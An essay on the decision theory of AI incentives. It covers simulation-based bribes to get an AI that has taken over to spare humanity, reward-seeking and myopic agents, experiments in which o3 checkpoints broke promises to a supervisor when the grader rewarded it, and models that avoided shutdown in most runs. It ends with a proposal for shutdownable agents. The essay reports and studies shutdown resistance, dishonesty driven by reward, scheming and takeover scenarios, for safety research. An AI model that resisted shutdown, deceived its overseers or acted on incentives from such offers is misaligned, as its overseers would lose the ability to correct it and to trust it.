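Elga is uneasy about his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with brains in vats that share his experiences, each of which will be tortured if it surrenders. With a hundred such brains and one Dup, he would assign probability 100/102 to being one of the brains, and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions, in what Elga calls a "brain race".

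### A thousand copies of a short-sighted agent

Some AI researchers hope to build short-sighted agents, which care only about the reward for their current answer and so have no reason to plot for the future. A hostile party could still influence such an agent by running 1,000 copies of it on the same input the real one receives and rewarding every copy that takes a particular action.

Suppose the ordinary answer is worth 1 in the real run and 0 in a simulated one, and the party's action is worth r in a simulated run and 0 in the real one. If the agent knows the 1,000 copies exist, then under Indifference its probability of being a copy is 1,000/1,001. The ordinary answer then has an expected value of 1/1,001 and the party's action has an expected value of r · 1,000/1,001, so the agent does what the party wants if r is above 0.001. The reward needed shrinks as the number of copies grows.

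An agent that only suspects the copies exist needs more than Indifference, which compares positions only within a single world. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the party exists, and only these runs count as observers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the probability that the agent is simulated is just under 1%, and r has to be above about 99. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability is 91%, and r only has to be above 0.1.

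CDT does not protect the agent, because in a simulated run the action causes the reward. Designing the agent to ignore its effects on other agents would not help either, because the party can use a very simple program, rather than another agent, to check the action and give the reward.

Developers can use the same method, as in the earlier case of an agent that can't tell a test from deployment. According to *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, such tests create conflicting incentives for a misaligned agent but not for an aligned one. If developers also run M copies that earn 1 for the ordinary answer, the hostile party must offer enough that 1,000r exceeds M + 1. This is another brain race, but developers have the advantage of knowing which inputs the real agent will receive.

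### Ten planets for sparing the Earth

People have also proposed using simulations to protect humanity from an AI that has already taken over. Rolf Nelson suggested this on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea as "anthropic capture". Matolcsi (2024) gives a detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it should use a small part of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does.

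The AI passes if it prevents other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. An AI that fails can expect at most a server to run on. The simulations are meant to influence a real AI in a world where humanity failed, because that AI can't tell whether it is in one of them.

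An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses 1 planet by sparing the Earth if its world is real, and gains 10 if it is simulated. Let s be the probability that it is simulated. Sparing the Earth then changes the number of planets it expects to have by

10s − (1 − s) = 11s − 1,

so the AI should spare the Earth if s is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi would pay only 2 planets to an AI that left just some humans alive. If this still cost the AI a planet, s would have to be above 1/3.

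The value of s depends on how likely humanity is to succeed. Suppose it succeeds with probability a and then runs n simulations. Under SIA, a simulated takeover gets weight a · n and a real one gets 1 − a, so the offer works if 10 · a · n is greater than 1 − a. If a is 1%, this takes at least ten simulations. Under SSA, if the reference class contains only AIs in this position, s equals a regardless of n, so with a at 1% the simulators would have to offer more than 99 planets in each simulation.

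The AI has to rewrite itself before it is intelligent enough to find out that its world is real. After that, it knows it has nothing to gain from the offer, and under both CDT and EDT it would take the planet. Matolcsi therefore withholds the reward from any AI that, before rewriting itself, tests whether it is in a simulation.

### Objections to the offer

Nate Soares, Levinstein's co-author on the termite case, had criticised weaker versions of the idea because humans can't build convincing simulations now, and can't persuade the AI to spare them by offering resources that the AI itself would have to provide. Matolcsi agrees, but replies that a far more advanced civilisation, in worlds where humanity succeeded, would run the simulations and provide the planets.

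Soares also saw no particular reason for an AI to expect that its simulators would reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi replies that the AI would ask who would want to simulate this moment in history, and that humanity's descendants have at least as good a reason as anyone else. Publishing the proposal and promising to carry it out is meant to give the AI evidence of this. But the AI must then guess the motives of unknown simulators, some of whom might reward the opposite behaviour. Weatherson's complaint about precise probabilities applies more strongly here than in Dr. Evil's case, because the AI has received no trustworthy message that the copies exist.

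Soares also objects that humanity's fate may already be nearly settled. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, a is about 1 in 4 × 10²², and the winners would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets for each one spared. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad, and argues that one can measure them from 200 years ago instead of from today. Civilisations whose history diverged from ours that early could have succeeded, and they could simulate an AI like ours.

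Soares adds that the winners wouldn't know what the AI in a lost world wanted. It might prefer giant gold obelisks to paperclips. This matters less if the simulators can see which AI they are simulating and give it planets to use as it likes. As long as simulated societies produce the various kinds of AI in the same proportions as real ones, every kind faces the same odds of being in a simulation.

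Finally, the winners might prefer to keep the planets for themselves. Matolcsi accepts that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, since it gives up several planets in one world to save a single planet in another. But Matolcsi expects at least some people to care enough about the humans in lost worlds to give up planets from their own share, and promises to do the same.

Soares suspects that a smart AI would refuse to give in to threats, and Matolcsi rules out torture, partly for moral reasons. The terms are harsher for an AI that mainly wants to survive. It would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, would have a 50% chance if it only spared the Earth, and would have at most a 25% chance if it did neither. Whether this is a threat depends on the alternative it is compared with. Without the simulators, the simulated AI would never have been run,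 and an AI with only conditional preferences can't rank a 25% chance of survival against never being run.

### Incentives from people the AI never meets

Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses offers like these in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), which focuses on AIs that mainly want to score well. An incentive is distant if it comes from someone who has not infiltrated the AI project and may never communicate with the AI. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen describes two ways to provide such an incentive. Whoever ends up in power can retroactively reward actions that helped them, or can simulate the AI and reward it in the simulation. Both require very few resources if all the AI wants is a high score.

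Mallen thinks it is plausible, but quite uncertain, that AIs would respond to such incentives. An AI is more likely to respond if it expects someone other than its developers to control these later rewards. The issue should be most salient in high-stakes work, such as monitoring another AI for sabotage, because many parties would want to influence the decision. AIs may be suspicious of such situations because training has taught them to watch for tests.

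How far ahead the AI looks matters too. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an AI that cares about rewards in the more distant future might act like a schemer (an AI that secretly works to gain power), because it expects a future AI to take over and reward those that helped. An AI that cares only about immediate reward has no reason to act for a reward that comes years later, but it may still respond if it believes it is in a simulation, where the reward could come at once.

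Mallen suggests several things that developers could do:

- They could give the AI most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. If it already has 95% of the reward it could ever want, nobody else can offer it more than the remaining 5%. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an unsatisfied AI to a hungry dog, which works hard for its trainer but is also quick to go after food from anywhere else.
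- They could make the AI more confident that they will stay in control. If this meant giving it false beliefs, its strategic advice would probably suffer, so Mallen would mainly consider it for AIs that monitor others.
- They could train copies in situations that look identical, using reward functions written by different people, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own.
- They could read the AI's reasoning and reject its output, or penalise it in training, if it considers incentives from anyone else.

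These proposals are speculative, and the last could backfire. Mallen warns in the same piece that training against bad behaviour can make an AI better at hiding it.

### An agent that cares only about its current run

Matolcsi's simulators have to offer real planets because a paperclip maximiser cares about the universe outside the simulation. An AI that wanted to cure real patients would have no use for a simulated cure, so it would act as if its run were real unless the simulators offered to help real patients. Simulators need far fewer resources to influence an agent that cares only about how its current run goes, because they can give it everything it wants inside the simulation, perhaps just by raising a number.

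But the agent's choice also affects whether anyone has a reason to simulate it. Suppose the hostile party in the earlier example certainly exists, predicts the agent perfectly, and runs the 1,000 copies only if the agent would comply. A policy of refusing then results in one real run, worth 1, while a policy of complying results in one real run worth 0 and 1,000 simulated runs worth r each. In the table, k is the value of each missing run, and m is the value of the user's request when no agent handles it.

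| Rule | Refuse | Comply | Complying is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-value, summed over runs | 1 + 1,000k | 1,000r | r is above k + 0.001 |
| Conditional-average | 1 | 0.999r | r is above 1.001 |
| Difference | 1 − m | −m | never |
| No-ranking | none | none | neither is better |

An agent that follows the difference rule resists the simulators' influence because a number inside a simulation doesn't make the world any better. It would stop resisting if the simulators rewarded it with something the rule counts as an improvement, which is why Armstrong wanted his AI to care less about worlds that look simulated.

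Under the fixed-value rule with k = 0, the agent gains from being known as easy to bribe, because this brings it 1,000 extra runs, none of which benefit the real user.

An agent that cares only about its current run, and doesn't yet know which one it is in, agrees with the conditional-average rule if it follows EDT. Refusing is evidence that nobody had a reason to copy it and that its run is real, so refusing is worth 1. Complying is evidence that it is almost certainly a copy, so complying is worth 0.999r. The party therefore has to offer an r above 1.001, about a thousand times what it would have to offer if it ran the copies whatever the agent chose. Under CDT, the agent takes the number of copies as given, and either choice can be stable. If it expects to refuse, it believes its run is real, so it refuses. If it expects to comply, it believes it is probably a copy, so it complies for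 any r above 0.001.

Threats work less well than bribes against an agent that follows EDT. Suppose the party punishes copies that refuse and gives nothing to those that comply. If it copies only agents that would comply, an agent that refuses is never a copy and gets the full 1 from its real run, however severe the punishment. To pressure such an agent, the party has to run copies of agents that refuse too, and punish them. It also has to convince the agent that it does this, as the Force did by telling Dr. Evil that Dup already existed.

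## AI models that care about reward only if they are being trained

Simulators influence an agent by rewarding what it does in runs they set up. Developers do much the same when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. They run the model on a task, and a grader gives the result a score, which is the model's reward. They then update the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

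Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not match a single conversation. If developers train a model to check its own work and they score the checking separately, the work and the check are different episodes. Several conversations that contribute to one result with a single score are all part of the same episode.

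Training may produce a model that cares about reward itself. Once people are using the model, developers train on only some of its episodes, or on none. Episodes they don't train on have no reward, so if a model wants reward on its current episode, its preference applies only if developers train on that episode.

### Reward if the episode is selected

Developers sometimes train on a random sample of the episodes in which people use a model. For the episodes they leave out, "reward" can still be defined as the score the model would have received if they had picked that episode. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has therefore suggested that a model that has learned to score well, but can't tell whether its episode will be used for training, might maximise reward conditioned on the episode being selected.

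Armstrong's counterfactual oracle has the same kind of preference, but it can't affect the chance of an erasure, whereas a model's behaviour may affect the chance that an episode is selected for training. For example, developers are especially likely to train on an episode in which the model did something they want to correct.

Suppose act X earns a reward of 10 and gives the episode a 10% chance of selection, while act Y earns 6 and gives it a 50% chance. Let k be the value of an episode that developers don't select.

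| Rule | X | Y | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-average | 10 | 6 | X |
| Reward times chance of selection | 1 | 3 | Y |
| Fixed-value | 1 + 0.9k | 3 + 0.5k | Y if k < 5, X if k > 5 |

Only a model that multiplies reward by the chance of selection prefers to be selected, and it gives up 4 points of reward to make selection more likely. Multiplying this way is the fixed-value rule with k = 0, so its choice depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If developers subtracted 8 from every reward, the model would switch to X.

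Another researcher raised this problem as an objection to the idea that models learn to want reward. Whenever developers ran such a model without meaning to train on the result, its main priority would be to persuade them to add the episode to the training data. Negative rewards might prevent this, but the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary. Christiano replied that training would discourage the behaviour, because a model that sacrifices reward to get selected does worse on the episodes that developers train on.

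Whether this reply works depends on the form of the update. Suppose a model currently chooses X and Y equally often. If the update weights each selected episode by its raw reward, the average push is 0.1 · 10 = 1 towards X and 0.5 · 6 = 3 towards Y, so Y becomes more common, contrary to Christiano's prediction. But training methods for language models usually subtract an average reward first. The average for the selected episodes is (1 + 3) / 0.6, or about 6.67. The push towards X is then 0.1 · (10 − 6.67) = 0.33, and the push towards Y is 0.5 · (6 − 6.67) = −0.33, so X becomes more common. Whatever mix the model starts with, this average lies between 6 and 10, so subtracting it makes the update favour X, the action with the higher average reward when selected.

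If selection depends entirely on behaviour, some behaviour may have no conditional average. Suppose developers credibly tell a model that they will train on an episode only if it misbehaves badly. Good behaviour then never leads to a selected episode, so there is nothing to average, just as the driver who always takes the first exit has no trips to average at the second junction. A model that followed the rule literally would misbehave just enough to be selected. Christiano answers that the misbehaviour would earn a low reward, so training would teach the model to ignore its effect on selection and do whatever would score well if developers trained on the episode. He grants that no simple English sentence describes the resulting behaviour.

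*Fitness-Seekers* also describes an influence-seeker, a model that does want to be selected because it wants to keep shaping what the AI does after training, even if this means giving up reward. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker, which wants reward on the current episode, by truthfully offering the model full control of its own reward in an isolated computer. The model would know that they won't deploy it if it accepts. In theory, the reward-seeker accepts, because never running again doesn't reduce its reward on the current episode, while the influence-seeker declines. In Williams's terms, the reward-seeker's desire is conditional and the influence-seeker's is categorical. The test works only if the model believes the offer.

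### Acting as if in training

In the same post, Mallen also distinguishes between conditioning and non-conditioning models. A conditioning model acts as though it were in training, however strong the evidence that it is not. If necessary, it imagines the most likely way it could still be in training. A non-conditioning model gives its desire for reward less weight as it becomes more confident that it is in ordinary use, so its other motives have more influence. This distinction concerns how the desire for reward weighs against everything else the model wants, whereas Christiano asked whether a model would trade reward for a better chance of selection.

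For example, suppose a model assigns a 1% chance to being in training. One answer would earn a reward of 10 in training but do nothing for the user. Another would earn no reward but help the user, which the model values at 1. A conditioning model compares 10 with 1 and gives the first answer. A non-conditioning model compares 0.01 · 10 = 0.1 with 1 and helps the user. It would give the first answer only if it assigned training a chance above 10%.

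If the model wanted only reward, this distinction would not matter in the example, because neither answer changes the chance that the model is in training.

Training may favour conditioning models, because a non-conditioning model sometimes makes less effort when it wrongly thinks training is over. Redwood Research notes that this pressure could be weak. If the model is always less confident during training that it is in ordinary use than it will be later, the two kinds of model behave almost identically until then. Which kind is safer depends on the model's other motives, because these will have more influence on a non-conditioning model once it believes training is over. They could include good motives, but also a wish for long-term power.

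### A button that penalises the next episode

Christiano's argument concerns a model's effect on whether its own episode counts. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Xu and Hubinger consider effects on other episodes. In their example, an agent can press a button that gives it a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. They want an agent that reliably presses the button, because refraining means giving up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive model would in training.

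Suppose pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and a penalty of 10 in the next, and the agent cares only about its current episode. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it presses, because any penalty it receives in this episode comes from the last one, which it can no longer affect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it refrains. The agent in the last episode probably reasoned in the same way, so if the current agent presses, it should expect that its predecessor pressed too, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it should expect that its predecessor refrained, for a total of 0. Xu and Hubinger write that such EDT agents might "press the button", but by their arithmetic the agents would refrain.

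The agents don't have to be exact copies. EDT favours refraining if the chance that the other party makes the same choice is above 0.55, as in Clippy's trade with Stapley. Here the other party is an earlier run of the agent, and neither run needs to value the other's reward.

The argument depends on what the agent knows. If an agent that follows EDT has already seen whether its predecessor pressed, its own choice is no longer evidence about that, so it presses. It also presses if it knows it is in the first episode, since it has no predecessor. An updateless agent would still refrain after seeing the penalty if its policy also determined what its predecessor did.

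### An agent that might be in a later run

Even a causal reasoner may refrain from pressing if it is unsure which run it is in. In a second version, pressing still gives the agent +1, but it also gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000, including the one that presses if it is past that step. An agent that gives probability p to being after step 1,000 expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it refrains if p is above 10%.

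If the agent knows how many steps there are and can't tell them apart, 1,112 steps are enough to bring p above 10%. If it doesn't know, the answer can depend on its view of self-locating belief. Suppose there is a 95% chance of 1,000 steps and a 5% chance of 10,000. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with only these agents in the reference class, p is 0.05 · 0.9 = 4.5%, so the agent presses. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent weights the prior probability of each length by its number of steps, so p rises to about 31% and the agent refrains. These figures include only the penalty from the agent's own press. If penalties add up, refraining is even more attractive under EDT, because pressing is also evidence that the other agents press.

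Xu and Hubinger give a simpler example with two selfish players, Alice and Bob. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose the game has an even chance of swapping their actions. Whenever exactly one of them defects, each player's expected payoff is then (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, because it gives 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector. This holds even though neither player cares about the other or treats their choices as correlated. Cooperating is better against either action if the chance of a swap is above one third.

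### Deferring in order to exist

In a third version, the agent's behaviour may determine whether it runs. The agent can press STOP, which ends the environment and gives it +1, or DEFERENCE, which gives it −1 and gives the agent of the previous episode +10. STOP seems better for an agent that already exists, but its predecessor may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and would have reason to allow only a successor that defers. Xu and Hubinger suggest that the agent may therefore press DEFERENCE to increase the chance that it exists. They call this a counterfactual mugging, after a thought experiment in which an agent pays for a benefit it would have received had things gone differently.

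Wanting reward in its own episode is not enough to make the agent reason this way. Suppose the predecessor predicts the agent perfectly and runs it only if it would defer. If the agent would defer, it gets a run worth −1. If it would stop, it never runs, which is worth k. The fixed-value rule therefore favours deferring only if k is below −1. With k = 0, the agent would prefer not running to deferring. If the predecessor is right nine times out of ten, the rule favours deferring only if k is below −1.25. The conditional-average rule favours stopping, because the few runs that a stopping agent gets are worth 1 each, whereas a deferring agent's runs are worth −1 each.

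Deferring is more attractive if the agent can expect a successor of its own. If pressing DEFERENCE lets a successor run, and the successor also defers, the agent loses 1 and receives 10, for a total of 9. It would get only 1 by stopping. CDT recommends deferring if the agent already expects its successor to defer, since pressing STOP would prevent the successor from running. EDT also lets the agent treat its own choice to defer as evidence that its successor will defer.

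Whether an agent presses the button doesn't reveal its reasoning. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent could care only about the current episode and have the goal of not pressing. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-sighted goal of this kind.

### The instance or the weights

Which runs an agent counts as its own also affects whether it needs evidential reasoning to refrain from pressing the button. A model might want reward only in its current episode, or in every episode run with the same weights. If it wants reward in every such episode, it can refrain for purely causal reasons, because pressing gains 1 for this run but loses 10 for the next. Such a model might also want more runs, depending on whether it adds up or averages their rewards and on how it values a run that doesn't happen.

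Researchers argued in March 2026 that either kind is plausible. The text that models learn from usually treats an AI as a single thing with a name, and developers train each model to have a consistent character. A model that starts to want reward may therefore begin with a broad idea of whose reward matters. As weak evidence, they cite a model that was trained to exploit its graders and sabotaged work that could affect only later episodes. However, Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single instance.

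Reinforcement learning can reduce a model's concern for reward in other runs if episodes affect each other. When several instances work on the same code and each is scored on its own part, an instance that neglects its part to help another loses reward. So does one that spends effort leaving useful clues for later episodes. If developers keep episodes separate, training does little to penalize this concern, so it may survive. The change from a model that also cares about reward in other runs to one that cares only about its own may also be small, since both already want reward.

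The researchers tentatively give a 55% chance that a near-future reward-seeking model will care only about the current episode. They divide the remaining 45% between models that would protect their wider aims from training and models that wouldn't. These figures are judgements about hypothetical models, and no experiment has measured the proportions.

An agent could also care about less than a whole episode. Redwood Research describes a model that cares only about the rewards that follow its current action, discounted by how late they arrive. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, this model behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode.

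### Learners that change their own inputs

The first experiments on learners that affect their own later inputs used much simpler systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner exploits its power to change the data it will receive. A news recommender, for instance, can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The second method resembles the program that balks on B so that it runs only on A.

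One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating gives 0 per round, and always defecting gives −1/2. The test has the same structure as the button case, with defecting in place of pressing. The designers set the learners to count only immediate reward, so the learners should have defected, and those with ordinary training almost always did.

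Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated, although each learner's own updates still counted only immediate reward. The replacement step may reward success over a longer period, but cooperation appeared even when replacement followed every step. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to have a high reward when the learners are compared.

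To isolate this second effect, they used a simple method called Q-learning, with no population. The learner estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, though in the test it acted at random 10% of the time. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that usually repeats its previous action mostly gets 0 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects, which makes cooperating look better than it is. Of 30 runs, 10 settled into cooperating most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

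These learners come closest to evidential steering. They estimate the average reward given an action, as EDT does, and that average reflects the correlation between the action and the situation in which they take it. They also bring about better situations for themselves by cooperating. But they do not represent their choices as evidence of anything, and the correlation comes from their own earlier behaviour. The effect was also fragile. Every learner defected unless the researchers started each run in the cooperative state and gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection.

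Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each one receives the results of another's actions, greatly reduced cooperation in the population tests. With Q-learning, no learner cooperated most of the time when they were moved this way.

A toy news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article gave similar results on a larger scale. Seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers returned more often if they liked what they saw. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The readership typically ended up as a single type within a few hundred steps. Moving recommenders between environments didn't help here. Because the designers had built the shift in readership into the environment, the experiment shows that a change of training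 method can increase the shift but doesn't measure how large it is on real websites.

### How much models care about graders

Language models can reason explicitly about their graders, and recent work measures how much this affects their behaviour. A model that wants to please its grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems.

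One experiment trains two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the experiment measures how far their behaviour follows the grader. Including the users' opposite preference matters because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing.

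Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that left out safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, to set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the tendency to side with the grader against each of the other three parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. Preferences between those other three parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short programming problems but uncertain in some comparisons on other tasks.

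Another test measured honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late checkpoint was therefore mostly honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly dishonest when it believed that only its developers wanted honesty. A second test, in which a model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

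*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) checks its measure on models that other developers had trained to cheat on tests. One version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, followed the grader's coding preference by 86 percentage points, up from 33 before that training. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the figure rose only from 2 to 15. The paper reports that these results match the developers' own view of how deeply each model had learned to cheat. The measure worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

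These results show that a model's beliefs about reward can greatly affect its behaviour, at least in the tasks tested. They don't show whether a model wants its episode to be selected, because the documents were all about what the grader rewards, not how a model's actions affect which episodes developers train on. The results therefore can't distinguish a model that would choose X from one that would choose Y. They also don't distinguish a model that values reward for itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

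### Which decision theory training encourages

Whether a model that wants to be selected treats its own choices as evidence also depends on its decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies learning in environments that respond to an agent's whole policy, as a predictor does. It proves that if certain common learning methods explore enough and settle on a policy, that policy must be one that CDT could endorse, meaning that each action it takes is best when the environment's response to the policy is held fixed. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking both boxes. In some problems, no such policy is stable, and the learner never settles.

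*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on whether this kind of training also changes a model's stated views. Kimi K2.6, a later model from Moonshot, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation gives each copy 1 point and mutual defection gives 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. When the model cooperates with probability p, the expected score is 2p − 1 for cooperating and 2p for defecting. Defecting is 1 point better whatever p is, so training reinforces it. But the model's average score is p, which falls to 0 as it learns to defect.

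The researchers trained Kimi on 32 prompts for 70 steps, comparing 16 answers to each prompt at every step. One prompt described two stallholders deciding whether to cut their prices. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner" or "decision theory", but Kimi usually recognised the game. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On 130 questions from a benchmark by Oesterheld and colleagues, Kimi switched from an answer that agreed only with EDT to one that agreed only with CDT in 24 cases, and switched the other way in 2.

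By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 samples. More capable models have so far been less sympathetic to CDT, so the effect seen in Kimi has evidently not dominated their training. The experiment used an unusually direct version of the dilemma, and the pressure might be much weaker in realistic training. Developers could also reverse the pressure by giving all the copies a shared score, or directly train the views they want. A commenter on the post suggested that models name FDT because people who ask about such a specialised topic usually favour it. Models' statements about decision theory may therefore be a poor guide to how they would act.

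Even a model that follows EDT won't always treat its choice as strong evidence about its copies. Language models choose partly at random, so two copies with the same probability of cooperating can still act differently. If a model already knows this probability exactly, its own choice gives it no further evidence about its copy, and EDT recommends defecting. If it knows only that the probability is either 0 or 1, its choice reveals what the copy will do, and EDT recommends cooperating. In an intermediate case, the model considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Cooperating then raises the expected chance that the copy cooperates to 2/3, for a score of 1/3, while defecting lowers it to 1/3, for a score of 2/3, so EDT again recommends defecting.

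### What would count as evidential steering

None of these experiments shows a model using evidential reasoning to influence how often it is run. The Q-learning agents exploited a correlation without reasoning about it. The o3 checkpoints responded to beliefs about reward, but their choices had no bearing on whether anyone would run or train them. Kimi's training changed its views about games in which the number of runs was fixed.

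A direct test could offer a model acts X and Y in two versions. In the first, developers decide whether to train on the episode after seeing what the model does. In the second, they have already decided, using an accurate prediction, and the model doesn't know the result. The chances of selection are 10% for X and 50% for Y in both versions. A model that cares only about its current episode would choose as follows:

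| Model | Developers decide afterwards | Developers have already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional average, CDT or EDT | X | X |
| Reward times chance of selection, CDT | Y | X |
| Reward times chance of selection, EDT | Y | Y |

Choosing Y in the first version would show only that a model wants to be selected, while choosing it in the second would suggest that the model treats its choice as evidence about a selection it can no longer affect. The researchers would still have to check that the model believed the set-up and wasn't giving up reward to benefit later runs.

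## Agents that compare only futures in which they run equally long

An agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers to be switched off has a reason to provoke them into doing so. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents that have neither preference. Such an agent compares two futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both. This is the no-ranking rule with a separate condition for each length of run.

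### Why ordinary preferences cause trouble

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) shows why this is difficult when the agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

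Suppose the agent earns money for its user, so it prefers a long run that earns $2 to a long run that earns $1. If it is indifferent between any given short run and the $1 long run, it must prefer the $2 long run to the short run. If it is instead indifferent between the short run and the $2 long run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 long run. However many amounts a long run could earn, at most one would make the agent indifferent between the long run and the short one. Every other amount gives it a reason to lengthen or shorten its run.

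If someone is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one makes them prefer it. For example, someone who is indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills will prefer whichever one gets a fourth. But someone who can't decide between a career as an accountant and one as a clown may still be undecided after one of the salaries goes up by a dollar. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap, and preferences with such gaps are incomplete.

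Thorstad doubts that the problem is as serious as arguments about AI catastrophe suggest. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply lowered the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining that complying meant continuing to request tasks. Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people may want to comply, whereas Thornley's proposal is for agents that turn out not to care about people.

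### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from when it starts until it shuts down. In Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST):

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

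Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. A POST agent would choose at random between a short run that earns $1 and a long run that earns $1, and also between that short run and a long run that earns $2, but would always choose the $2 long run over the $1 long run. Only an agent with incomplete preferences can have this pattern. Unlike in the choice between careers, no improvement is large enough to create a preference between the short run and the long one, so the agent would not prefer even a long run that earned a billion dollars to the $1 short run.

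Incomplete preferences may leave an agent open to a money pump, a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. For an engineer, it matters only that an agent can do this, even though some philosophers consider it irrational.

### From POST to not resisting shutdown

If resisting shutdown were certain to lead to a long run and complying to a short one, a POST agent would choose between them at random, and so would sometimes resist. Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces this choice, because it never gives any length of run a probability of 0. An agent that did could never raise that probability, whatever it later observed, and would accept ruinous bets against that length. Resisting and complying therefore leave the same lengths possible and change only how likely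 each one is.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent has no preference between two gambles unless they leave exactly the same lengths possible. Thornley derives this from POST and three conditions on competent choice, one of which is that preferences never form a cycle.
2. An agent that has no preference between several outcomes doesn't pay to make one of them more likely. If a customer is happy to let a wheel pick her ice cream flavour, she won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel.
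3. The agent therefore never pays to change how long it runs, which Thornley calls Neutrality. More exactly, suppose gambles X and Y leave the same lengths possible. If X is at least as good as Y given every length, and better given some length, the agent chooses X.
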